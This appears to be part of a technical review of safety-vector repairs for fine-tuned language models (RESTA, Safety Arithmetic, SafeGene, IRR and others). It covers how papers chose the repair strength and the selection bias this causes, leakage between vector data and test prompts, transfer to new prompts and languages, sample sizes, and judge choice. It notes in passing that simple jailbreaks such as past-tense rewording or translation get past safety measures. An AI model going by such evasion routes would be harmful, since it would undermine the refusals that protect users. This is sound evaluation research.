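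Their search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws candidate coefficients from a bell curve, scores each resulting model on a validation set, and shifts the curve towards the best candidates. It then repeats the process. The score is a weighted sum of medical accuracy and safety. They tried one pair of coefficients for the whole model and a separate pair for every layer. These are results for Lingshu-7B, with RESTA for comparison:

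| Measure | Before repair | One pair | A pair per layer | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 47.5% | 90.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Safe answers, medical requests hidden in images | 34.7% | 78.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy on questions about medical images | 67.4% | 66.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| Average accuracy on eight medical tests | 61.6% | 60.6% | 59.2% | 48.0% |

The search for one pair restored much of the safety and lowered average accuracy by one point. With a pair per layer, safety was almost perfect, but accuracy on medical images fell by nine points. A weighted sum permits this because a large enough gain in safety can outweigh any loss of accuracy. A rule that limited the loss of accuracy would reject the model if nine points exceeded the limit. The score also does not measure over-refusal. RESTA's lower accuracy may partly reflect its coefficient. If RESTA ran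 at a fixed strength, the comparison measures the benefit of tuning as well as the difference between methods.

Zhao, Mou and colleagues also tested three random settings from the first round of the search to show that the search matters. These averaged 44% accuracy on a Chinese medical exam, with a standard deviation of 27 points, against 75% for the pair of coefficients the search chose. This is good evidence that a careless choice can greatly reduce accuracy, but not that an elaborate search is needed, because a simple grid over the same two coefficients might have found an equally good pair.

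When there are more coefficients to choose, some algorithms need fewer tests than a grid. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting to try, needs fewer tests than evolutionary methods such as CMA-ES when the only unknowns are continuous coefficients. In *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization*, ten random tests and nine guided ones came within 0.59 points of the best result, which took 56 guided tests to find. For a single γ, most grids need fewer than 19 tests.

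No study seems to have measured how much such searches overfit when the goal is safety. The risk should grow with the number of coefficients. Two per layer makes 56 in a 28-layer model, and the algorithm may test hundreds of combinations on the same prompts. Scoring each round's best candidate on a second set of harmful prompts, without letting the search use those scores, would show when further improvement on the selection set no longer improves results on the second set.

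## How published papers chose their coefficients

Papers on safety vectors often give a coefficient without identifying the prompts used to choose it. A repair tends to look safer on those prompts than on new ones. The table below covers six methods, five of which have already appeared. The sixth is IRR (Identify, Remove and Recalibrate), from Wu, Lu and colleagues' *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024). IRR uses the safety vector to find the weights that fine-tuning moved against it, rather than adding the vector to the model. It resets the ones that matter most for refusals to their safety-trained values, then adjusts the other weights to preserve task performance. Its equivalent of γ is the share of weights it resets.

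| Method | Setting | How the researchers picked it | Prompts behind the choice | Vector data and test prompts | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | γ = 0.5 for every model | Worked "stably across tasks"; little budget for tuning | Not stated; the published sweep uses CatQA | 100 of CatQA's 550 questions trained the vector | Its own variants, at the same γ |
| Safety Arithmetic | 2 to 3, on the largest 10% of entries | "Empirically"; the 10% from a plot of harmful compliance and MMLU | Not stated | All of NicheHazardQA trains the vector and also tests it | Settings of outside methods not stated |
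| LSSF | Weight 1.5, threshold 0.9 | Not stated | Not stated | Different datasets | RESTA at one value |
| SafeGene | One learned coefficient per layer, in 70% of layers | Short training run; the 70% did best in an ablation | Separate examples for the coefficients; BeaverTails, also a test, for the 70% | Separate examples, partly from the same collection | Default settings |
| EnchTable | β = 0.1 | A default; a sweep found about 0.12 safest | Sweep on one coding model | Different datasets | One result per method |
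| IRR | A range of reset shares | Whole curves | – | Different datasets | RESTA over a whole curve, with the same vector |

"Not stated" means only that the paper doesn't describe the choice. The researchers may have kept the first value they tried, copied one from earlier work, or tuned it on separate prompts or on the test prompts themselves. Readers can't tell which, so they should allow for some bias in the results without assuming bad practice.

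### The reasons behind each value

Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that tuning γ for each task could give a better balance, and that they lacked the budget to test this widely. They don't explain how they judged that 0.5 was stable. They probably didn't choose it to get the best score on CatQA, since γ = 1 was safer in their own sweep and reduced task performance only slightly. They also used 0.5 for all ten fine-tuned models, which leaves less room for lucky choices than a separate value for each model.

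In the main text of Safety Arithmetic, Hazra and colleagues write that they did no hyperparameter search, but in the appendix they give a coefficient between 2 and 3 and say they determined it empirically. Both statements could be true if they tried a few values informally. They don't report which value they used for each model, so readers can't reproduce the edits exactly from the paper.

The paper explains the trimming step better. It plots harmful compliance and the MMLU score against the share of the harm vector's entries that were kept. Keeping more entries lowered the MMLU score, and the paper settles on 10%. This was partly a choice of strength too, because keeping more entries makes the vector longer. The paper doesn't name the harmful prompts used for the plot.

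*LSSF* doesn't explain its threshold of 0.9 or its weight of 1.5. Its sweep on the medical model suggests that any threshold above 0.8 would have been about as safe there. The paper offers no similar evidence for the weight, which it varied only at a threshold of 0.5. It documents a less important setting more fully, the number of harmful questions used to find its directions. For a Llama model trained on Yahoo Answers, accuracy rose from 54% with 16 questions to 64% with 64, then stayed at 63% to 64% up to 512.

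EnchTable's default of β = 0.1 was not the safest value in its own sweep, which is some evidence that Wu, Li and colleagues didn't tune it to that result. They did have another choice, however, because they tested three versions of the method:

| Layers edited | Unsafe rate, code | Unsafe rate, maths | Unsafe rate, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Feed-forward | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
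| Both | 4.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

In their introduction, they quote the medical result of the feed-forward version, the best of the three. They used the attention version for later experiments because it needs less computation, so those results don't depend on picking the best version.

SafeGene has the cleanest procedure for choosing coefficients, because Wang, Kou and colleagues keep all their safety examples apart from the test sets. But the share of layers that receive the vector also affects the strength of the repair. They tested shares from 50% to 100% on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, and 70% worked best. BeaverTails is also one of the three safety tests they report, so their BeaverTails result has some selection bias.

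### Overlap between the vector's data and the test

A safety vector can also score unfairly well on a test if its training data include the test questions. The unaligned model learns particular harmful answers to those questions, and adding the safety vector reverses that training, making the same answers less likely. The test then measures both the removal of memorised answers and the general return of refusals. A careful study needs separate sets of harmful prompts for building the vector, choosing γ and testing the result.

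RESTA's vector comes from 100 CatQA questions, and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't state whether they removed these before scoring models on CatQA. The published percentages suggest that they didn't. Llama-2's score of 2.18% is 12 out of 550. After full fine-tuning and repair, the Hindi and maths models scored 1.27% and 1.82%, which are 7 and 10 out of 550. Removing the 100 questions would leave 450, and no whole number out of 450 gives any of these percentages. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-4 left some answers unlabelled, and excluding those answers would change the denominator. RESTA's public code might show whether the questions were removed.

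The overlap could in principle matter a great deal, because Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the 100 questions from those that a model fine-tuned on English Alpaca had answered harmfully. The English low-rank model that they later repaired gave harmful answers to about 183 of the 550 questions before the repair and 74 after it. If this was the model used to choose the 100 questions, and the repair fixed all of them, harmful answers to the other 450 fell only from about 83 to 74, and nearly all of the improvement came from questions used to compute the vector.

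Results on other questions make this extreme case very unlikely. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the data used to make the vector covered CatQA's categories, and they tested three more sets partly for that reason. For the English low-rank model, the repair cut harmful compliance by 59% on CatQA, 61% on HarmfulQA, 68% on a sample of AdvBench and 55% on DangerousQA. If memorised answers explained most of the CatQA result, the cuts on the other three sets should have been much smaller.

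In Safety Arithmetic, Hazra and colleagues train the harm vector on all of NicheHazardQA, a set of about 388 unethical questions, and then test on the same questions. Their results for the weight change alone allow a rough check of the effect of this overlap. The table shows the percentage by which the weight change reduced harmful compliance on each set. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful instructions.

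| Model | NicheHazardQA (training questions) | AdvBench | DangerousQA | HarmfulQA | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat model | 70% | 35% | 29% | 63% | 41% |
| Mistral chat model | 8% | 35% | 12% | 21% | 27% |
| WizardMath | 17% | 36% | 8% | 33% | 47% |
| LlamaMath | 65% | 65% | 56% | 63% | 35% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca (code) | 33% | 33% | 42% | 44% | 12% |

The overlap doesn't seem to have made much difference overall. If it had greatly improved the results, the first column should consistently have the largest numbers, but it is clearly the largest only for Llama-2 and is the smallest for Mistral. Differences in difficulty between the sets could still hide a moderate effect. Training the vector on half of NicheHazardQA and comparing results on the two halves would be a better check.

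Even when the vector and the test use different datasets, the vector can share data with the fine-tuning that caused the damage. In some experiments, *LSSF* mixed harmful question-and-answer pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF collection into the fine-tuning data, and it built the safety vector from 500 pairs in the same collection. Wu, Lu and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind with BeaverTails. In these cases, the training that the vector reverses closely resembles the training that weakened the model. Such a model is probably easier to repair than one that lost its refusals by learning from harmless data, so a coefficient that works in one case may not suit the other.

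### How much choosing on the test set can help

As the grid-search example showed, the best of ten equally good settings looks safer than it is. If a team chooses γ on the same 200 harmful prompts that it uses for its final result, and the true harmful compliance rate is 10%, the standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200) = 2.1 percentage points.

The lowest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors below zero. The best-looking value will therefore have a measured rate of about 6.7%, 3.3 points below its true rate.

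The bias is smaller in a real sweep, where every setting faces the same prompts, because only prompts on which the judge's labels differ between settings can change the ranking. If any two settings get different labels on a share f of the n prompts, the expected bias is about

c × √(f ÷ 2n),

where c depends on the number of settings and is 1.54 for ten. With independent errors and a true rate of 10%, f is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, which gives the 3.3 points again. Neighbouring values of γ produce similar models, so f is probably much smaller in practice. If the labels differ on 4% of prompts, or 8 out of 200, the bias is 1.5 points.

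| Equally good settings tested | c | Bias with independent errors | Bias if 4% of labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |

Anyone with the labels from a sweep can estimate the bias this way by counting how many labels differ between settings. The estimate will usually be too high, because some settings really are worse than others and are unlikely to score best by luck. Using four times as many prompts halves the bias if f stays the same.

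Selection bias of this size cannot explain RESTA's main result, a 20-point drop in average harmful compliance on CatQA for the low-rank models. Even if Bhardwaj and colleagues had tried ten coefficients on CatQA without reporting it, and all the errors were independent, the bias with 550 questions would be only about 2 points. Selection matters much more when two methods differ by a few points, as competing repairs often do.

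Wang, Kou and colleagues used the BeaverTails test set to choose SafeGene's share of layers. For Qwen2.5-7B, SafeGene's average harmful compliance on that set was 34.6%, compared with 39.2% for SaLoRA, the best of the three baselines. If they tried six shares of layers and all six were equally good, selection on the 1,733 BeaverTails prompts would add at most about 1.5 points to SafeGene's apparent 4.6-point lead, so selection probably explains less than a third of it. On DirectRefusal, which they didn't use to choose the share of layers, SafeGene's lead was only 1.4 points, and both SaLoRA and SafeMERGE beat it on the film-review task. The smaller lead gives a better idea of how SafeGene might compare on a new test, though differences between the two sets of prompts could also explain why the leads differ.

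### Fair comparisons with other methods

Selection bias favors a tuned method over a baseline run at a single value, but the larger problem is usually that the baseline may be running at the wrong strength. In the invented example used earlier for limits on side effects, a repair at γ = 0.5 left harmful compliance at 40% and task accuracy at 59.5%, while the same repair at γ = 1 gave 16% and 58%. A team that called the first setting the baseline and the second its new method could report 24 points less harmful compliance with a loss of only 1.5 points in accuracy, even though the two methods are identical.

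A baseline can also run at too high a strength, which may have happened when *LSSF* ran RESTA at γ = 1. A similar problem may affect the untrimmed harm vector that Hazra and colleagues use as a baseline. In the two chat models, subtracting the full vector slightly increased harmful compliance in nine of ten comparisons, such as from 19.8% to 21.7% for Llama-2 on AdvBench. If they used the same coefficient of 2 to 3 as for the trimmed vector, the full vector changed the weights much more, and a smaller coefficient might have worked better. The comparison supports trimming at that strength, but it can't show that a trimmed vector is better than a full vector used at the full vector's best strength.

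Wang, Kou and colleagues ran every baseline at its default settings but adjusted SafeGene's coefficients to each fine-tuned model. This adjustment explains only a small part of SafeGene's lead, because even with every coefficient fixed at 1, its harmful compliance on BeaverTails was 36.0%, compared with 39.2% to 42.9% for the baselines. But they have shown only that SafeGene beats the other methods at their defaults, and some of those methods might improve with tuning. SafeMERGE tried a few coefficients for its RESTA baseline, which is fairer than using a single value, but it tried none above RESTA's default of 0.5 and so would have missed any better setting there.

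The better approach is to compare methods at the same level of safety, or over their whole curves:

1. Give each method its own range of strengths, from almost no effect to a clear loss of task accuracy. The same numerical range is not fair, because γ means different things for different vectors.
2. Test the same number of settings for each method. A method with two settings to tune can easily get 25 tries while its baseline gets five, which also gives it more selection bias.
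3. Before looking at the results, pick one or more target rates of harmful compliance.
4. Estimate each method's task accuracy and over-refusal at each target, by drawing a straight line between the two nearest tested settings.

These invented results show why one setting per method is not enough:

| Method | Mild repair | Medium repair | Strong repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful compliance, accuracy | 12%, 64% | 6%, 62% | 3%, 57% |
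| B: harmful compliance, accuracy | 10%, 63% | 4%, 61% | 2%, 58% |

At the medium settings, B is safer and A is more accurate, so neither is clearly better. At a target of 5% harmful compliance, A's estimated accuracy is 60.3% and B's is 61.3%. At 10%, A is slightly ahead, with 63.3% against 63.0%. The curves cross, so the better method depends on how much harmful compliance is acceptable. A single summary number, such as the area under each curve, would not show this.

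Wu, Lu and colleagues compare IRR and RESTA using full curves of task performance against safety. Both methods use the same safety vector, so differences in vector training can't explain the results. RESTA's task performance hardly changed at first as safety improved, but fell as the repair got stronger, especially for code and Chinese. IRR kept more task performance at high levels of safety. The table gives the main setting for each method in fully fine-tuned Llama-2 models. The two safety columns show the percentage of answers that the judge labelled safe, and the last column shows the score on school maths problems, HumanEval coding problems or a Chinese multiple-choice exam.

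| Model | Harmful questions | Jailbreaks | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before repair | 80.1% | 35.3% | 43.1% |
| Maths, RESTA | 99.3% | 77.0% | 41.9% |
| Maths, IRR | 99.6% | 79.7% | 42.9% |
| Code, before repair | 70.0% | 27.4% | 19.0% |
| Code, RESTA | 98.8% | 78.6% | 14.9% |
| Code, IRR | 99.0% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| Chinese, before repair | 90.1% | 56.2% | 36.9% |
| Chinese, RESTA | 98.8% | 88.9% | 33.0% |
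| Chinese, IRR | 98.8% | 85.3% | 37.1% |

The two methods are almost equally safe on direct harmful questions, so their task scores are worth comparing. IRR scores 1.0 point higher in maths and about 4 points higher in each of the other two tasks. The coding difference is less certain than it looks, because 4 points is only about seven of HumanEval's 164 problems.

Models that are equally safe on one measure may differ on another. The two Chinese models gave the same share of safe answers to direct questions, but RESTA's model was 3.6 points safer under jailbreaks. That extra safety may account for some of the accuracy it lost. We can't tell from a single pair of settings, but we can from the curves for jailbreaks, where Wu, Lu and colleagues report that IRR was also ahead.

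To check whether the result depended on one particular vector, they also trained a second on another 1,000 pairs from BeaverTails and repeated the comparison for low-rank maths models. IRR again kept more accuracy at a given level of safety. This is strong evidence that IRR has a better trade-off than RESTA on these models.

Their results for Safe LoRA are less reliable. The baseline's scores are identical in the maths and Chinese tables, including a task score of 22.61%, even though the tasks are different. At least one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

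### The case for a fixed default

A team that fixes its coefficient before seeing any test results can't fit it to chance errors in the test. For example, running RESTA at γ = 0.5 on a new set of prompts gives a fair estimate of how it performs at that setting. Many people will use a repair at its default setting because they may not have the prompts or the time to tune it. Comparing methods at their defaults shows these people which one works best without tuning, and limits the advantage a team could give its own method by tuning it more carefully than the others.

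This defence works only if the default was chosen without using the test data. A value chosen using CatQA is not a neutral choice for testing on CatQA, though another team can fairly use it on different prompts. A fixed value also gives an unbiased result only for that setting, not for the method as a whole.

For someone repairing a model, the wrong strength is usually a bigger risk than selection bias. In the invented example, harmful compliance was 24 points higher at γ = 0.5 than at γ = 1, while choosing among ten settings on 200 prompts inflated the result by at most about 3.3 points. Testing the chosen model once on new prompts removes that bias and keeps the benefit of tuning. A paper can report this test alongside the default setting's results and the full curve, so readers can see how much of a method's advantage depends on the choice of γ.

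## Does the result hold on new harmful prompts

A test on new harmful prompts can show whether the repair still reduces harmful answers, whether the chosen γ is still the best one, and whether the method that performed best on the old prompts still does. Most papers on safety vectors test only the first of these, by running the repaired model on a few more benchmarks at the γ already chosen.

### Whether the repair still works

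RESTA's safety vector comes from CatQA questions, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested their repaired models on 196 questions from HarmfulQA, 200 instructions from AdvBench and the 200 questions in DangerousQA. The table gives average harmful compliance for the five fine-tuned models before and after the repair at γ = 0.5.

| Prompt set | Original Llama-2 | Low-rank fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
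|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.18% | 33.57% → 13.22% | 22.16% → 4.68% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.53% | 18.21% → 5.85% | 10.60% → 1.54% |
| AdvBench sample | 1.51% | 29.74% → 10.28% | 16.49% → 3.57% |
| DangerousQA | 1.51% | 7.83% → 2.46% | 5.69% → 0.75% |

For AdvBench and DangerousQA, the last column is recalculated from the five models' rates, because the published averages don't match them.

After low-rank fine-tuning, RESTA cut harmful compliance by 65% to 69% on the three other sets, compared with 61% on CatQA. After full fine-tuning, it cut harmful compliance by 78% to 87% on those sets, compared with 79% on CatQA. This is strong evidence that RESTA's benefit extends beyond CatQA, at least for direct questions in English.

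Some HarmfulQA questions may overlap with CatQA's, as Bhardwaj and colleagues accept, although they call the two sets' topics disjoint. HarmfulQA sorts questions by academic subject and CatQA sorts them by type of harm, so a question about writing malware could fit under science and technology in HarmfulQA and under malware in CatQA. Two of the researchers also created HarmfulQA, so the two sets may share a style. AdvBench and DangerousQA provide better evidence that the result holds on new prompts, because other researchers wrote them.

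SafeGene's results vary more. Wang, Kou and colleagues made their weakened model with examples from the BeaverTails training set, so the BeaverTails test is close to the data they used. For Qwen2.5-7B, SafeGene cut average harmful compliance by 30% on BeaverTails (from 49.6% to 34.6%) but by only 12% on AdvBench (from 33.7% to 29.8%). The repaired model was safer than the original Qwen on BeaverTails but less safe on AdvBench. For Llama-3-8B, the cut was larger on AdvBench. Averaged over all five model families, the cuts were almost equal, at 28% and 29%. An average over several models can therefore hide poor transfer in the model someone wants to repair.

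### Other languages

Bhardwaj and colleagues also translated CatQA into Vietnamese and Chinese, and tested the models they had fine-tuned on Chinese and English data. These are the averages for those two models after low-rank fine-tuning, with the same two models' English results for comparison:

| Language of the questions | Original Llama-2 | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Lost safety restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
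| English | 2.2% | 34.6% | 14.3% | 63% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 60% |
| Chinese | 15.3% | 55.1% | 37.8% | 44% |

The last column divides the drop in harmful compliance after the repair by the rise that fine-tuning caused. This adjusts for Llama-2 being less safe in Vietnamese and Chinese than in English even before fine-tuning. By this measure, the repair worked almost as well in Vietnamese as in English, but clearly worse in Chinese. The second-to-last column, however, shows the rates users would encounter. The repaired models still answered more than a quarter of the harmful questions in Vietnamese and more than a third in Chinese.

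After full fine-tuning, the repair lowered the Vietnamese rate from 45.5% to 24.1%, restoring 61% of the lost safety, compared with 79% in English. The Chinese results after full fine-tuning are probably a copying mistake, because both models' repaired rates match, to two decimal places, the Vietnamese rates after low-rank fine-tuning.

Even these tests may overstate how well the repair transfers, because only the language is new. The translated questions ask for the same things as the English ones, which include the 100 questions used to build the safety vector. Transfer might be weaker for Chinese questions on other topics.

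The model in RESTA's published sweep shows why the language of the selection set matters. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned it on Chinese data, so its users would probably write in Chinese, but they ran the sweep on CatQA in English. At γ = 0.5, the model's harmful compliance was 15.0% in English and 38.9% in Chinese. A larger γ might have lowered the Chinese rate, but they published no sweep in Chinese.

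### Whether the same coefficient is still the best

A new set of harmful prompts may or may not change the best γ, depending on the rule for choosing it. In the invented margin model used earlier, suppose the new prompts are harder to refuse, so their mean refusal margin starts at −1 instead of −0.5:

| γ | Harmful compliance, selection prompts | Harmful compliance, new prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
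| 0.75 | 27% | 45% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| 1.25 | 8% | 19% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 11% | 31% |
| 1.75 | 2% | 5% | 40% |

One possible rule is to choose the smallest γ that brings harmful compliance below 10%. This gives 1.25 on the selection prompts but 1.75 on the new ones. At 1.25, the model gives harmful answers to 19% of the new prompts.

A rule that minimises harmful compliance while keeping over-refusal below 20% selects γ = 1 on both sets of harmful prompts. As long as a larger γ keeps reducing harmful answers, the rule selects the largest γ within the over-refusal limit, whichever harmful prompts are used. Harmful compliance at that γ still rises from 16% on the original prompts to 31% on the new ones. Someone who uses this rule therefore needs new harmless prompts to check the choice of γ, and new harmful prompts to measure how safe the model is. If harmful compliance starts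 to rise again at large γ, as it did in EnchTable's sweep, the turning point could differ between prompt sets, and so could the γ that the rule selects.

Published results suggest that refusal rates are likely to shift on new harmful prompts. At γ = 1, one of the RESTA models in *LSSF* refused 86% of HarmfulQA prompts but only 33% of AdvBench prompts, so a γ that meets a target on one set can miss it badly on another. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares its method for making models refuse selected kinds of request with ordinary weight arithmetic. It set the arithmetic's coefficient separately for each model and category of harm, so that the two methods' refusal rates on harmful prompts would match. This is only weak evidence that different harms need different coefficients, because the refusal rate being matched could also vary by category.

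No published study appears to choose γ on one set of harmful prompts and then report the whole curve on another. *SafeMERGE* comes closest. For a Llama-3.1 maths model, it tuned its method on 20% of the test data and evaluated it on the other 80%. The scores were statistically consistent with its main results, which used the full test sets for tuning. This is some evidence that the original tuning hadn't fitted chance errors, but both parts came from the same benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the setting suits new kinds of prompt.

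*SafeMERGE* also describes tuning on the test set as standard practice, because popular sets such as HEx-PHI have no separate validation prompts. It attributes the practice to all its baselines, including RESTA, but RESTA's own paper doesn't confirm this.

### Whether the ranking of methods holds

Safety Arithmetic contains a clear reversal. Hazra and colleagues tested its two parts separately on the Mistral chat model. One part subtracts a trimmed harm vector from the weights, and the other adds a vector to the activations. These are the harmful compliance rates:

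| Prompt set | Weight change alone | Activation change alone |
|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 52.0% | 40.0% |
| AdvBench | 39.8% | 44.2% |
| HarmfulQA | 39.0% | 45.7% |
| NicheHazardQA | 37.8% | 39.9% |
| HEx-PHI | 40.0% | 47.6% |

Someone who tested only on DangerousQA would choose the activation change, which did worse on the other four sets. The gaps on DangerousQA (24 of 200 questions) and HarmfulQA (about 130 of 1,960) are probably both too large to be due to chance.

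Rankings were more stable when Wang, Kou and colleagues compared SafeGene with three other methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and four tasks. In six of the eight combinations of model and task, the four methods ranked in the same order on BeaverTails as on DirectRefusal. SafeGene came first on BeaverTails in all eight and on DirectRefusal in seven. Wu, Lu and colleagues likewise found that IRR outperformed RESTA on both direct harmful questions and jailbreaks.

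Small leads are much less reliable. After full fine-tuning, RESTA with DARE was slightly safer than plain RESTA on CatQA (4.34% against 4.68%) but slightly less safe on HarmfulQA, AdvBench and DangerousQA. All four gaps were below 0.7 points, too small to justify preferring either version.

### What counts as a new prompt set

A new set of harmful prompts should come from different authors than the prompts used to build the vector or choose γ, cover other topics and word its requests differently. It should contain no near-copies of those earlier prompts. If the model will serve users who write in several languages, the set should include those languages.

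Many AdvBench prompts are near-copies of each other. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity of every pair of its 520 prompts. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the prompts were nearly identical to at least one other, and at 0.99, more than 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K maths problems. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced its own set of 510 harmful behaviours, counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench. HarmBench is much less repetitive, but 16% of its prompts still had a near-copy at 0.85 in Golchin and Wetter's analysis.

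If a team chooses γ on a random half of AdvBench and tests on the other half, many test prompts will have a near-copy in the half used to choose γ. The team should instead group similar prompts and keep each group on one side of the split. This matters for current work because SafeGene and *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* both report results on all 520 prompts.

Sets with different names can also share prompts. *JailbreakBench* (2024) took 18% of its harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. The other 55% were original. Other sets share a source without copying each other. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers harmful requests in specialised fields, used text embeddings to compare its prompts with those of three older sets. The overlap was 18.6% with BeaverTails, which draws on the same source data, and 5.1% and 5.7% with the other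 two.

Sets that share no prompts can still be worded similarly. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) describe AdvBench's prompts as simple and highly repetitive, and criticise common sets for relying on short, single-turn requests in English. They suggest this lack of variety helps explain the success of simple jailbreaks, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. A repair tested only on direct English requests could leave the same weaknesses in place.

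When two prompt sets differ, they often differ in several ways at once. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared five open benchmarks and found that one focused on privacy while another emphasised self-harm, and that prompt lengths differed significantly. If harmful compliance rises on a new benchmark, the total alone can't show whether the topics or the prompt lengths caused it, so results for each topic and language are more useful.

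### A test with three sets of prompts

A full test needs three sets of harmful prompts, called A, B and C here:

1. Remove near-copies within and between the sets. Text embeddings can find the most similar pairs, but someone should read the borderline ones.
2. Train the unaligned model on A and compute the safety vector.
3. Choose γ on B, together with task examples and harmless prompts, and record the rule as well as the value.
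4. Run the fine-tuned model and the repaired model once on C. Report both harmful compliance rates with 95% intervals.
5. Only then, run the other values of γ on C. Apply the same rule to these results and see which γ it would have picked.

Step 4 gives the main result, and step 5 measures how well the choice of γ carried over. The team must keep the recorded γ, because replacing it with the one from step 5 would make C a selection set. If the rule limits over-refusal or lost accuracy, steps 4 and 5 also need new harmless prompts and task examples.

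The distance between the two values of γ matters less than the difference in harmful compliance they produce on C. Suppose the best value is 0.5 on B and 0.8 on C. The choice made on B carried over well if harmful compliance on C is 4% at 0.5 and 3.5% at 0.8, but not if it is 15% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.8. The measured difference will tend to be slightly too large, because the best value on C owes some of its advantage to luck.

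A paper should also state explicitly that nobody used C earlier. For example, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), a paper on safety training, reports that none of its models used HarmBench data for training or selection. Other teams will still start tuning on a public set eventually, so Beyer and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors provide separate training and test prompts and regularly release new held-out ones, for instance every quarter.

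### How many prompts the test needs

Most harmful-prompt sets are too small to measure low rates precisely. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size at 100 to 500 prompts and cite evaluations with as few as 40. They recommend reporting uncertainty, for instance with the Clopper–Pearson interval. For k harmful answers to n prompts, its 95% limits are the rates p that satisfy

lower limit: P(k or more harmful answers) = 2.5%

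upper limit: P(k or fewer harmful answers) = 2.5%.

If a repaired model gives 4 harmful answers to 200 prompts, the measured rate is 2%, with a confidence interval from 0.55% to 5.04%, so the true rate could plausibly be more than twice the measured one. With 20 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, the measured rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 1.2% to 3.1%. Even no harmful answers to 200 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.8%.

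Comparing two models takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 5% and 2%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each model needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 588 prompts,

where p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.02 and p̄ is their average, 0.035. With 200 prompts each, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 37%.

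This calculation assumes that the two models answer different prompts. Fewer prompts are usually needed if both models answer the same ones and their labels are compared on each prompt. If the labels differ on 5% of prompts, about 430 prompts are enough.

Near-copies add little information to a prompt set, because a model will usually treat them alike. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, counts its 200 harmful queries as only 162 after removing duplicates. An interval based on all 200 would be too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or about 1.11. The effect is larger for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. If all 520 were independent, ten harmful answers would give an interval of about 0.9% to 3.5%. If the set contains only 58 independent requests, the equivalent result is about one harmful answer in 58, with an interval from almost zero to 9%. The right interval is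 probably between these two in width, since models don't always treat similar prompts alike.

These limits also apply to RESTA's result on HarmfulQA. After full fine-tuning and repair, average harmful compliance was 1.54%, almost the same as the original Llama-2's 1.53%. But the original figure comes from only 3 harmful answers to 196 questions, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.4%. The repair may have restored all the lost safety on these questions, but a remaining difference of one or two percentage points would be easy to miss.

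## Does the result hold under another judge

A harmful compliance rate depends on the judge as well as the prompts. Two judges can label the same answers so differently that a repair looks excellent under one and mediocre under the other. The judge can also affect the choice of γ, because stronger repairs change how a model words its answers, and some wordings mislead some judges.

### What each judge labels

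| Method | Judge | What it labels | Score in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | GPT-4 with written instructions | Whether an answer is harmful | Harmful share of the answers GPT-4 labelled |
| Safety Arithmetic | GPT-4 with written instructions | Whether an answer is harmful, after an explanation | Harmful share of all answers |
| LSSF | Llama Guard 3 | Whether an answer is unsafe under any of 14 hazard categories | Safe share, called the refusal rate |
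| SafeGene | Beaver-dam-7B, trained on BeaverTails | Whether a question and its answer are harmful together | Harmful share of all answers |

The refusal rate in *LSSF* can include answers that are not refusals, because a warning or an evasive reply can also be safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* compared harm and compliance in models fine-tuned on Alpaca. It labelled the same answers for harm with Llama Guard 3 and for compliance with the SORRY-Bench classifier, which decides whether an answer does what the user asked. Compliance was generally more common than harm, so many safe answers were not refusals. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful answers became rarer between the first and fifth pass through the training data while compliance rose overall, so the choice of which version to use would depend on the measure.

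In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative with different political views. A Llama model replied with a vague prediction about the economy, while a Mistral model listed insults. The SORRY-Bench classifier counted both replies as compliance, but Perspective API, a Google tool that scores toxic language from 0 to 1, gave the Llama reply 0.04 and the Mistral reply 0.90. Neither judge is wrong, but a γ that reduces one measure may reduce the other much less.

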